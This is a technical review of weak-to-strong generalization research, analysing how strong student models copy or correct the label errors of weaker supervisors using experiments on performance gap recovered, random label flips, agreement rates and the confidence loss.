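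Small models' accuracy rose at first but began to fall once the training items were too hard for them. A weak supervisor normally trains on its whole half of the dataset, including items that are too hard for it, which may add to its errors. Training it only on items it can handle might improve its labels, but selecting those items requires gold labels and several trained models.

Burns and colleagues trained models only on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models did well on average and often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The models therefore learned little about the hardest puzzles from easy ones, and a student trained by a chess supervisor that was reliable only on easy puzzles would probably have the same weakness on hard ones.

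### Labels for tokens and labels for documents

The amount of text a weak label covers, from a single word to a whole document, affects whether a student outperforms its supervisor. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used classifiers to identify medical text they wanted to remove from pretraining data. Some of the classifiers judge each token, and others judge the whole document.

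For their weak-to-strong test, Rathi and Radford used two language models with 13 million and 224 million parameters. Each is a pair of models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so it can use context on both sides of a token. They left the language models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on each one's internal features. They trained the weak classifier on up to half of the labeled data, had it label the other half, and trained the strong classifier on those labels.

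In a weak-to-strong comparison using the same pair of models and the same collection of text, the student outperformed its supervisor on token labels but was consistently worse on document labels. However, the student is smaller than the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisors that EleutherAI and Wen et al. used, and the result may not hold for fine-tuned language models.

One possible cause, which Rathi and Radford do not establish, is that the token classifiers had many more labels to learn from. The full training set had 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, so half of it provides about 4.1 million token labels but only 64,000 document labels. More labels help errors average out, but by less than the 64-to-1 ratio suggests, because a supervisor may mislabel many tokens in a document for the same reason.

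The document task also seems to leave less room for improvement. When Rathi and Radford trained the 224-million-parameter classifier without weak labels, it scored an F1 of 0.941 on documents and 0.894 on tokens. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are medical with the share of medical items that the classifier flags. A small gap between supervisor and ceiling makes gains hard to see, but it does not explain why the student did worse than its supervisor.

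The document-level errors may follow a pattern that the student can learn. One sample text is about hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A small model that relies on medical words might flag the whole article, and a student whose features represent those words well could learn the same error. With token-level labeling, the same confusion would mislabel only a few tokens. The weak document labels may also have favored one class and moved the student's cutoff, which could lower its F1. The texts also changed, from mostly academic papers in training to only web pages in the test set.

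The token classifiers also read the surrounding text, so the two tasks differ in how much text each label covers but not necessarily in how much the model reads. The result therefore does not show that weak supervisors are worse on long inputs. Sorting the document errors by length and by share of medical tokens would show whether they occur in long documents or in ones that mix medical and other text.

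A second experiment by Rathi and Radford shows that coarse labels with systematic errors can still be useful for training. They gave every token the label of its whole document or sentence, as judged by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. If 300 tokens of a 1,000-token medical document are medical, the document's label is wrong for the other 700. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at labeling individual tokens than classifiers trained on token-by-token labels. Ordinary words appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so their labels conflict, while words like "catheter" appear mostly in medical ones. The errors were fully determined by the document, but they largely averaged out for a classifier that judged one token at a time.

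## Small-model errors against random flips at the same accuracy

To find out how much it matters where the errors fall, researchers have to keep the number of errors fixed. They can flip gold labels at random until the accuracy equals the weak supervisor's, then train the same student model on each set of labels. If the student does better with the random flips than with the real weak labels, the number of errors does not fully explain the harm the supervisor's errors do.

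Burns and colleagues made this comparison in an appendix to their 2023 paper, first with simple classifiers, where they could control exactly what the student was able to copy, and then with fine-tuned language models.

### Probes on science questions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal features without changing the model. Burns and colleagues recorded the features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family for every SciQ item. They trained weak probes that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, each on 10,000 items with gold labels. Each weak probe then gave hard labels to another 13,000 items, and the researchers used those labels to train student probes that had more features than the weak probe.

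A student in this setup can reproduce all of its supervisor's labels, right or wrong, by giving no weight to the extra features. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, but they still didn't copy the labels perfectly, probably because they had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

As a control, Burns and colleagues flipped gold labels at random to match the accuracy of each weak probe, which ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.

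Even random flips make labels less useful. As a rule of thumb, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels when a share r of them is flipped. The 13,000 labels are therefore about as useful as 6,200 correct ones at 84.5% accuracy, and only about 300 at 57.6%. Matched random flips show what a student can achieve when errors follow no pattern, which is less than it can achieve with gold labels.

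The last probe experiment combined both kinds of error. Burns and colleagues took the labels of the 300-feature probe, which were 80.3% accurate, and randomly flipped up to 10% of them. A student trained with all the features reached close to the probe's original accuracy. Flipping a tenth of the labels lowers their accuracy to about 74%, so the student removed the added flips but kept the errors it could reproduce.

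This result makes performance gap recovered (PGR) harder to interpret. Suppose the ceiling in this experiment were 88%. A student that climbs from 74% back to 80% would have a PGR of about 0.43, similar to many results on real datasets, without having corrected any of the probe's systematic errors. A student can therefore have a positive PGR even if it copies every error it is able to copy.

Adding randomness to real weak labels does not remove their systematic errors. When Burns and colleagues added it on their main task, students were worse at predicting the weak labels, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

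Probes are simpler than fine-tuned models, which can change their features during training. But Burns and colleagues found that weak-to-strong results on eight language datasets followed much the same trends with probes as with fine-tuning, so the probe experiments are probably informative about fine-tuned students too.

### Six label sets with the same error rate

With fine-tuned language models, Burns and colleagues compared the real weak labels with five artificial sets. They started each artificial set from gold labels and flipped as many as the weak supervisor had got wrong. They flipped labels on:

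- random items
- the longest prompts, counted in characters
- the shortest prompts
- the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the items on which the strong ceiling was most confidently right

They plot PGR for three datasets, with and without the confidence loss, on a scale from −1 to 1. They give no numerical values but report that PGR varied wildly between label sets and that random flips generalized well.

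A simple calculation shows why the sets should differ so much. Suppose the labels are 70% accurate and the ceiling model is 90% accurate, with all its errors among the 30% of items where its confidence is lowest. Suppose also that length is unrelated to difficulty and that the student learns whatever pattern the label errors follow.

| Where the labels are wrong | What the student learns | Student accuracy | PGR |
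|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | Its best answer everywhere | 90% | 1 |
| Items the ceiling is least sure about | The opposite of its best answer when unsure | 80% | 0.5 |
| The longest items | The opposite of its best answer on long items | 66% | −0.2 |
| Items the ceiling is most confidently right about | The opposite of its best answer when very sure | 60% | −0.5 |

Reversing the student's best answer lowers accuracy by 10 points on the items it is least sure about, where that answer is right only two times in three, and by the full 30 points on the items it is most sure about. PGR in the length row is below zero because the student repeats most of the label errors on long items (27 of the 30 points) and adds its own errors on short ones (7 points). These predictions assume the student learns the pattern fully, but an actual student may stop training before it does.

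*SIMIT* (2026), which trains vision-language models on questions they generate themselves, similarly argues that errors concentrated on the model's existing mistakes reinforce them, while errors unrelated to the input do not. In the table, errors on items the student answers with low confidence also do more damage than random flips, though less than errors on items it reliably gets right.

The label sets differ more clearly in their training curves. Burns and colleagues tracked how often the student agreed with its labels over two passes through the data, separately for right and wrong labels. With random flips, generalization often improved throughout, because the student learned from the correct labels and not the errors. With errors on the longest prompts, the student began to learn the errors much sooner. With real weak labels, the student often generalized well for a while and then learned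 the supervisor's errors.

Real small-model errors are therefore predictable enough for the student to learn eventually, unlike random flips, but harder to learn than errors that follow an obvious surface cue such as length. Because the student learns them late, it matters a lot when training stops. Across the language datasets, stopping at the best gold-label accuracy instead of at the end of training raised PGR by 15 percentage points. If the errors were random flips, a student that had not begun to memorize individual items would gain little from stopping early.

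### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In an experiment on nine of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept the weak labels the same but added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every label just by repeating the verdict.

| Student training | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
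|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

With plain fine-tuning, the gain nearly disappeared, falling to 0.002 with an uncertainty of only 0.003. The confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks, but the average gain of 0.046 had an uncertainty of 0.108, so the results differed a lot between tasks.

Both versions of the task had the same errors on the same items. Only the student's ability to predict those errors changed, so a measurement made with one student may not hold for another.

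Burns and colleagues ran the experiment because they were concerned that ordinary weak-to-strong results might overstate how well human supervision would work on future systems. The strong models they tested may lack the features needed to imitate a small model's predictions, but a superhuman model that had read a great deal of human writing would probably be good at predicting human judgments.

On the original tasks, a PGR of 0.2 is much closer to the copying extreme than to 1. But a student can also fall short of the ceiling because soft labels near 0.5 teach it little, or because training stopped before it had learned the task, so a PGR of 0.2 doesn't imply that the student copied 80% of the errors.

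### Limits of the comparison

The evidence for the six label sets comes from three datasets, and Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality. Readers therefore cannot check whether the datasets include long passages. This matters for the label sets based on length, because in a dataset of one-line questions the longest prompts may differ from the rest by only a few words, and the student would have more trouble learning the pattern. All of the models belong to one family, so the supervisor and the student shared a general architecture and pretraining data, which may make the supervisor's errors easier to learn.

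Random flips differ from a small model's errors in more than which examples are mislabeled. On the language datasets, the real weak labels are soft, so low-confidence mistakes do little harm, while a flipped gold label is always hard. Random flips also affect both classes at nearly the same rate, whereas a real supervisor may be biased toward one class. The difference between the two results therefore combines the effects of error location, label confidence and class bias.

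A closer control would keep the supervisor's soft labels and shuffle them among items with the same gold label. For example, the probabilities the supervisor gave to 5,000 true "yes" items would be randomly reassigned among those items. Shuffling would preserve the accuracy, the error rate in each class and the spread of confidence, and would remove only the link between the errors and the content of the items. No published weak-to-strong study seems to have used this control.

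No study seems to have repeated the comparison of six label sets with open models. EleutherAI's rerun of the basic setup did not include matched random flips. The other matched comparisons come from different settings, and their results do not all agree.

In Kim and colleagues' book classification experiment, random errors lowered a network's accuracy by less than one point, while the same number of errors by GPT-4o-mini lowered it by about 17. An earlier paper, *Strength from Weakness* (2020), found no such penalty for model errors on images. It trained a network to 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the network's predictions as weak labels. For the control, it kept each correct label with a 90% chance and otherwise drew one of the ten classes at random, which gives an accuracy of 91%.

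*Strength from Weakness* uses correct labels as well as weak ones, and its experiment measured how quickly test error fell as the number of correct labels grew. The rate is given as an exponent: at 0.5, four times as many correct labels halve the error, and at 1 they cut it to a quarter. The exponent was about 0.45 without weak labels. With plenty of weak labels, it was 0.97 when they came from the trained network and 0.81 when they were random. The trained network's errors thus did no more harm than random ones, and perhaps less. But correct labels can repair a systematic error later in training, and the student in a weak-to-strong experiment gets none.

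### Preference labels from a very small model

A small model's errors can also be milder than random flips. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, on human judgments of which of two chatbot replies is better. OPT-125M then labeled new pairs, and a student with 1.3 billion parameters learned to write replies from those labels. A separate, larger reward model scored the student's replies.

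The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. Tao and Li trained students on all of its labels, only those that matched the human choice, and only those that contradicted it. Before fine-tuning, the student scored about 2.2.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with humans | Score of the student's replies |
|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only matching labels | 100% | 4.78 |
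| Only contradicting labels | 0% | 4.01 |

Removing every label that humans disagreed with did not help. This filter also discarded 39% of the pairs, which may have offset any benefit from cleaner labels. The student improved even when trained on labels that always contradicted the human choice. One likely reason is that the procedure first trains the student to write the replies that the small model preferred, and an untrained model can learn what a chatbot's answer looks like even from a slightly worse reply.

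The errors also fell mostly on nearly tied pairs. Where the small model agreed with the humans, its preferred reply scored on average 2.27 points higher than the other. Where it disagreed, its preferred reply scored only 0.36 points lower on average, and it scored higher in 44% of these cases. GPT-4 had similar trouble with these pairs. When Tao and Li asked it to judge each pair ten times, its most common answer made up 84% of the verdicts where the small model and the humans agreed and 66% where they disagreed.

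The preferred reply scored 1.52 points higher on average with human labels and 1.23 points higher with the small model's labels. If 39.4% of the human labels had flipped at random, matching the small model's error rate, clear and close pairs would have flipped equally often, and the average gap would have shrunk to 1.52 × (0.606 − 0.394), or about 0.32. By this rough measure, the small model's labels kept about 80% of the gap in quality, compared with about 20% for random flips. Tao and Li also report, from a separate test, that the noise in the weak labels appears to behave differently from random noise.

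The calculation relies on one reward model's scores, and the human labels also contain errors. Tao and Li therefore question accuracy on human preferences as a measure, and they dispute Burns and colleagues' conclusion that weak supervision works poorly for preferences. However, the two studies measure different things. A reward model that is wrong on many near ties can have a low PGR and still be good enough to teach a student to write better replies.

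Science questions have no near ties of this kind, since an answer is either right or wrong. The result is therefore most relevant to tasks where the gold label is a matter of degree.

### Searching for the wrong labels

When labels are flipped uniformly at random, no rule based only on the input can predict which ones are wrong. If a selector can use the input alone to find unusually accurate labels, that is evidence that the errors are not random.

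Selectors that also use the label can detect errors by comparing it with a strong model's own answers. For example, a student that can already name the capital of France can detect a wrong label on that question whether the error was random or systematic. The success of such a selector is therefore weak evidence of where the small model errs.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) builds a selector by training a small network to predict whether the small model's answer is correct, using the model's last-layer features at the end of the answer. The training needs gold labels, but these can come from another dataset. For multiple-choice questions, the paper trains the network on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and applies it unchanged to five other benchmarks, including SciQ.

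The network separated right from wrong answers with a ROC AUC of 0.92 on multiple-choice questions, 0.91 on chess puzzles and 0.83 to 0.84 on two math datasets. Of the multiple-choice labels the network selected, 98% were right, although the small models answered only about half of the questions correctly. These results are the clearest evidence so far that a small model's labeling errors follow a pattern. But most of the small models were pretrained and not fine-tuned on gold labels for the task, so their errors may differ from those of a standard weak supervisor.

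Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained larger students on the same number of labels chosen in different ways. The table gives average accuracy on the five multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Small model → student | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Labels chosen by the trust function | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
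| OLMo2-1B → 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

In the OLMo2 rows, students trained on labels chosen by the trust function did almost as well as students trained on gold labels. Choosing the labels the small model was most confident about barely helped, which suggests that its stated confidence missed most of the information its internal features contained about its errors. Across eight model pairings, students trained with the trust function were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on gold labels in five, better in one and worse in two.

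With Qwen3, a 14B student trained on even randomly chosen weak labels came within a point of one trained on gold labels. Either the label errors largely averaged out, or the student needed to learn little more than the answer format. Training on gold labels randomly flipped to match the weak labels' accuracy would help tell these explanations apart.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's accuracy as the baseline, not the supervisor's, so their recovery figures are not PGRs. With random weak labels, the 13B OLMo2 student recovered only 12% of the gain that gold labels brought. Its PGR would be about 0.83, measured from the small model's score of 43.1%, because PGR also counts what the student already knew before training.

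The trust function became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so it probably learns signs of error that are partly specific to a kind of task. A student might learn the same signs if its features resemble the small model's, but the experiment does not test this because the trust function uses the small model's features, not the student's.

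In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues use a separate labeled dataset to train the strong student model to predict whether it can answer a given question correctly. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a smoothed weak label, with 90% of the weight on the original label and 10% on the labels of items with similar features.

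The method raised PGR in all six combinations of dataset and supervisor. The smallest improvement was on BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, from 0.04 to 0.15, and the largest was on SciQ with Qwen-1.8B, from 0.45 to 0.71. With Qwen-1.8B, Lang and colleagues also tested each part separately. Without the selector, the method only matched plain training on CosmosQA but kept more than half of its accuracy gain on SciQ and BoolQ. Smoothing helps if a wrong label has mostly correct labels around it, so some of the errors on those two datasets may have been scattered.

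The selector is not evidence that the supervisor's errors follow a pattern, because replacing weak labels with the student's own correct answers would also remove random flips. The selector may also have its own pattern. Of the six SciQ examples that Lang and colleagues print, the three with scores above 99% all pair a question with its right answer, and the three with scores below 14% all pair a question with a near miss, such as "respiratory sacs" for the alveoli. Six examples are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one held in general, the student would replace weak labels mostly on true "yes" items, and the remaining weak labels would fall mostly on true "no" items.

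EleutherAI tried to find bad labels without gold labels. It trained simple probes on Llama 3 8B's middle-layer features to predict the weak labels, then dropped the 10% of items where the probe's prediction differed most from the label. One probe was a logistic regression, and another used a vote among the 50 most similar items. A third filter, TopoFilter, also targets labels that are out of place among similar items. On seven datasets, its first step alone removed more than 10% of the data.

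All of these filters did worse overall than training on the full set, though they occasionally helped on individual datasets. Training the student on the probe's predictions instead of the weak labels also did poorly. Having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself brought no consistent gain over two rounds and did poorly too.

A probe trained on weak labels can only flag labels that differ from those of similar items. If the supervisor mislabels most of a group, the probe learns the wrong label and flags the few correct ones, so filtering makes the errors more uniform. Scattered errors are easier for the probe to find, but a student that averages over similar items already discounts them, so dropping them adds little. These filters' failure therefore doesn't show whether the errors are clustered or random. Another explanation, from EleutherAI, is that plain training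 may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

The trust function had two advantages over these probes. It learned from gold labels to recognize the small model's errors, and its students were compared with students trained on equally few labels. EleutherAI's filtered students were compared with one trained on the whole set. A researcher with a pool of weak labels can always train on all of them, so the full pool is the more demanding comparison for any selector.

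Comparing against random flips at the same accuracy would make these selection results easier to interpret. A trust function that uses only the small model's features should detect random flips with a ROC AUC of about 0.5, whereas a selector based on the student's knowledge should work about as well on them as on real weak labels. If the knowledge-based selector did much worse on the real labels, the supervisor would be making many of its mistakes on questions the student cannot answer either.

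## How many of the supervisor's errors the student copies

Two students with the same accuracy can differ in how many of their supervisor's wrong answers they repeat and how many mistakes they make elsewhere. Researchers can measure this by comparing each student's answers with the supervisor's, item by item, on a test set that neither model trained on.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Agreement is the share of test items on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. It is more informative when researchers compute it separately for the items the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. If the supervisor is right, every disagreement is a student error. If the supervisor is wrong on a yes/no item, every agreement is a student error, because the only other answer is correct. Therefore:

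student error = (share right) × (disagreement there) + (share wrong) × (agreement there)

A commenter on an online forum used the charts that Burns and colleagues published for their language tasks to estimate how often the student copies the supervisor's errors. The supervisor was about 60% accurate. The student disagreed with the supervisor on about 10% of the items the supervisor got right and agreed with it on about 70% of the items it got wrong. The 70% is a middle value, since the figure depends heavily on the student's size. The student's error rate is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. If the student had erred 10% of the time on both sets, its error rate would have been 10%. The commenter concluded that the supervisor's errors were already the main obstacle to higher accuracy, because 28 of the 34 points came from items the supervisor got wrong.

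In this example, the student corrects the supervisor's errors on 12% of the data and gets wrong another 6% that the supervisor labeled correctly, so the student's accuracy is 66%. The formula is exact only for two classes. In chess, a student can reject a wrong move and choose another wrong one, so the formula gives only the lowest error rate the student could have.

Accuracy alone cannot show how much a student copies. In the BoolQ results of Lang, Huang and Li, GPT-2 was 64.9% accurate and its student 65.9%. Several kinds of student fit those two numbers:

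| Disagreement where the supervisor is right | Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 79% | 86% |
| 20% | 60% | 73% |
| 30% | 42% | 60% |

The first student is nearly a copy of GPT-2, while the last rejects most of GPT-2's errors and makes many of its own. Overall agreement would settle which one Lang and colleagues had trained. For yes/no tasks, rearranging the formula gives:

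agreement on the supervisor's errors = 0.5 + (overall agreement − student accuracy) / (2 × supervisor's error rate)

In the 60% example, overall agreement is 82%, so the student copies 0.5 + 0.16/0.8 = 0.7, or 70%, of the supervisor's errors. Readers can calculate this share for any study that reports overall agreement and the two accuracies. The student copies more than half of the supervisor's errors if and only if overall agreement is higher than the student's accuracy.

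Researchers can compute overall agreement without gold labels, but they need gold labels to compute the accuracies, which is an obstacle when nobody can check the answers. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to determine whether a student beats its supervisor.

### Items that both models find hard

Another participant in the forum discussion objected that not all of the 28 points come from copying, because the student may be unable to answer some of those items. Even a large model trained on gold labels makes mistakes, and many of them are probably on items that a small model also gets wrong.

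The strong ceiling never saw the weak labels, so its agreement with the supervisor's errors shows how much agreement to expect without copying. Suppose the ceiling also mislabels 20% of the items the supervisor got wrong. This figure is an assumption, since the agreement charts do not include the ceiling. Of the student's 70% agreement with the supervisor's errors, 20 percentage points would then reflect shared difficulty and 50 would reflect copying. Of the student's 34 points of error, copying would account for 20 (0.4 × 0.5) and shared difficulty for 8 (0.4 × 0.2). The other 6 are on items the supervisor got right.

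If the ceiling errs on 20% of the items the supervisor got wrong and, like the student, on 10% of the items the supervisor got right, it is 86% accurate. The student is then 20 points below the ceiling, all because of copying, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 6/26, or 0.23. But if the ceiling errs on 50% of the items the supervisor got wrong, copying lowers the student's accuracy by only 8 points. The forum reading therefore cannot show how much the student copies until somebody measures the ceiling's error rate on those items.

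Subtracting the ceiling's agreement still counts other damage from bad labels as copying. Wrong labels give the student less to learn from, so it may miss items it would otherwise get right, even if it isn't imitating the supervisor. A student trained on matched random flips would be a stricter baseline because it suffers that damage too.

### Agreement in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues (2023) measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on language tasks, chess and reward modeling. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which they take as a sign that the student imitates some of the supervisor's errors. A small excess would not show imitation, because it can also arise when both models find the same items hard. For example, the assumed ceiling above would agree with the supervisor on 62% of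 items, slightly more than the supervisor's 60% accuracy. The student's 82% agreement is too high to explain that way.

Burns and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to imitate and were trained without early stopping. The trend was strongest on items the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when they measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier work on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, that found a similar difficulty even in models with enough capacity.

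A larger student also knows more, however, so it would miss fewer of these items even with gold labels. Here is a hypothetical comparison of two students with the same 60% supervisor. Each student and its ceiling disagree with the supervisor on 10% of the items it got right:

| Student | Agreement on supervisor's errors | Its ceiling's agreement | Share of avoidable errors it copies | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
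| Smaller | 85% | 60% | 25 of 40 points (62.5%) | 0 |
| Larger | 70% | 20% | 50 of 80 points (62.5%) | 0.23 |

The larger student repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors and has a higher PGR, but each student copies the same share of the errors that its own ceiling avoids. The published trend therefore shows that larger students end up with fewer of the supervisor's errors, which matters in practice, but not that they are more resistant to wrong labels.

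Even a student that copies errors may have learned something about the right answers. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train a linear probe on the large model's final features. Without any fine-tuning of the model, the probe was 72% accurate on average, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probe reached 78%, noticeably higher than plain weak-to-strong training. Fine-tuning on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to read from the features, so part of the copying may happen at the last step, where the model turns its features into an answer.

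### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Students learn the supervisor's errors at varying rates. In reward modeling, gold-label accuracy fell early in training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call this overfitting to the weak labels. When the two were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

Stopping training at the best gold-label accuracy typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling, a third of the gain on the language tasks. Both gains may be slightly overstated, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance.

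Oh, Song and Yun (2025) derive a similar sequence mathematically in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Their weak model is a linear convolutional network, and their strong model adds a layer of nonlinear units. The data contain signals of varying difficulty mixed with noise unrelated to the label. When data is abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but the paper also reports that training for too long can then lower its accuracy. When data is scarce, the student overfits its training set, and whether this does harm depends on the amount of data. These networks are far simpler than language models, but the result shows that a student's accuracy can rise and then fall without anything specific to language.

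Overfitting late in training explains little of the weak result in reward modeling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) there almost never exceeds 0.2, even when the two models are close in size, so gaining 5 points by avoiding overfitting would still leave most of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that it worked better to first train the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. Combined with stopping training early using gold labels, it brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. Students may therefore do poorly in reward modeling partly because they don't already represent what makes a reply good, in addition to any errors they copy. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models,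 so the extra text may have given the student examples of good answers that a real weak supervisor could not supply.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss is a direct attempt to reduce copying. In EleutherAI's version of the formula, the student trains toward a mixture of the weak label and its own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × (weak label) + α × (student's verdict, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no")

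Suppose α is 0.5 and the true answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the student gives it 0.3. Plain training would pull the student up toward 0.7. The mixed target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the student barely moves and still answers "no". At α = 0.5, the target stays on the student's side of the cutoff unless the weak label is completely certain.

The loss also protects the student's mistakes. If the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student wrongly gives it 0.6, the target is 0.65, and training makes the student slightly more wrong. The loss should therefore help when the student's answers are more reliable than the weak labels on the items where they conflict.

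The results on language tasks fit this account. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models do worse even with gold labels.

Burns and colleagues tested whether the confidence loss worked by reducing copying. Agreement with the supervisor fell significantly, mainly because the students repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few settings, agreement even dropped below the student's accuracy, which by the rearranged formula means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using gold labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of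 PGR with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Open-model experiments mostly cover smaller gaps between student and supervisor. EleutherAI's student has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor. If pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as EleutherAI assumes, the student used 256 times as much compute, a gap of about 2.4 orders of magnitude. The original models spanned seven. The original chart shows that the loss has little effect at gaps this small, which may explain why EleutherAI found only a weak benefit. EleutherAI also tried penalizing uncertain predictions and training only on items about which the student was unsure, so that weak labels could not overturn its confident answers. Neither method was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

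### Data, training time and future models

The students in these experiments may have copied little only because they saw limited data and trained briefly. With unlimited weak labels, they should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a regression model in which the student has biased data from both a source task and a weak supervisor. Plain weak training does not converge on the truth in that model, however much data the student gets, because no mixture of the two sources generally removes the bias.

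An experiment with almost no data gives some support to this view. Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Smaller students did poorly, but the largest ones matched or beat students fine-tuned on the full set of weak labels. Five examples can show a capable model what the task is but can hardly teach it a pattern of errors. However, the large models may have done well because many of the tasks probably resemble text from their pretraining. A cleaner test would vary the number of weak labels and measure how often the student and the ceiling model each agree with the supervisor's errors.

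Future students may also be better at predicting their supervisors, which is the concern that motivated putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt. Burns and colleagues propose checking their results by having third graders supervise today's strongest models, and they note that human errors may differ in kind from those of small models. The concern may also apply to experiments with newer open models, since the supervisor's habits may be easier to learn if the students' pretraining data include text written by similar models.

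### When supervisor and student err on different items

A student has more to learn from a supervisor whose knowledge complements its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this complementary knowledge predicts how much students gain. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of the original language tasks using the confidence loss.

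Before training, Goel and colleagues measured how similar the supervisor's answers were to those of the untrained student. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each 70% accurate on yes/no items agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If they instead agree on 79%, which is halfway between 58% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also takes the models' probabilities into account. A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would predict.

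Students gained more accuracy on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, it was −0.35, still statistically significant. Similarity therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains by itself, but only 12% of the variation left after that control. Much of the raw correlation probably arises because a student that starts far below its supervisor both answers differently and has more room to improve. Goel and colleagues caution that the correlation does not establish cause, since showing cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

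Theoretical work usually relates the gain to misfit, the student's disagreement with its labels after training, whereas Goel and colleagues' measure is available beforehand.

They also sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling got them right, which separates copying from shared difficulty more directly than subtraction does. Their average accuracies were 79.2% for the supervisor, 82.5% for the student and 86.3% for the ceiling, a PGR of 0.46. They also give a higher limit of 89.2% for a student that fully used the supervisor's knowledge as well as its own. If that limit counts an item as solved whenever either model gets it right, the items divide as follows:

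| | Ceiling right | Ceiling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 76.3% | 2.9% |
| Supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The supervisor is wrong on 20.8% of examples, and the ceiling model is also wrong on about half of these (10.8% of all examples). If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 3%. A large part of what looks like copying in a simple agreement figure could therefore come from examples that are hard for both models, at least for pairs of similar size.

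On examples where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The student got the other 28.1% wrong, which is about 2.8% of the whole test set and a sixth of the student's 17.5% total error. In the forum example, copying made up well over half of the student's error under the assumed ceiling. The two results are compatible because the supervisors here were much more accurate, the models were closer in size, and the students trained with the confidence loss.

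Even the 28.1% probably overstates copying. The sorting selects items that one gold-trained model got right, and a second copy trained with another random seed would miss some of them. On items that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained model got wrong, the student's accuracy was 42.2%. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but random guessing on yes/no items would score 50%, and a second gold-trained copy would also get some of these items right. Training that second copy would provide the missing baseline for both figures.

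The students also reverted to their initial beliefs more often on test items than on training items, so measuring agreement on the training set would overstate how much the supervisor's errors carry over to new questions.

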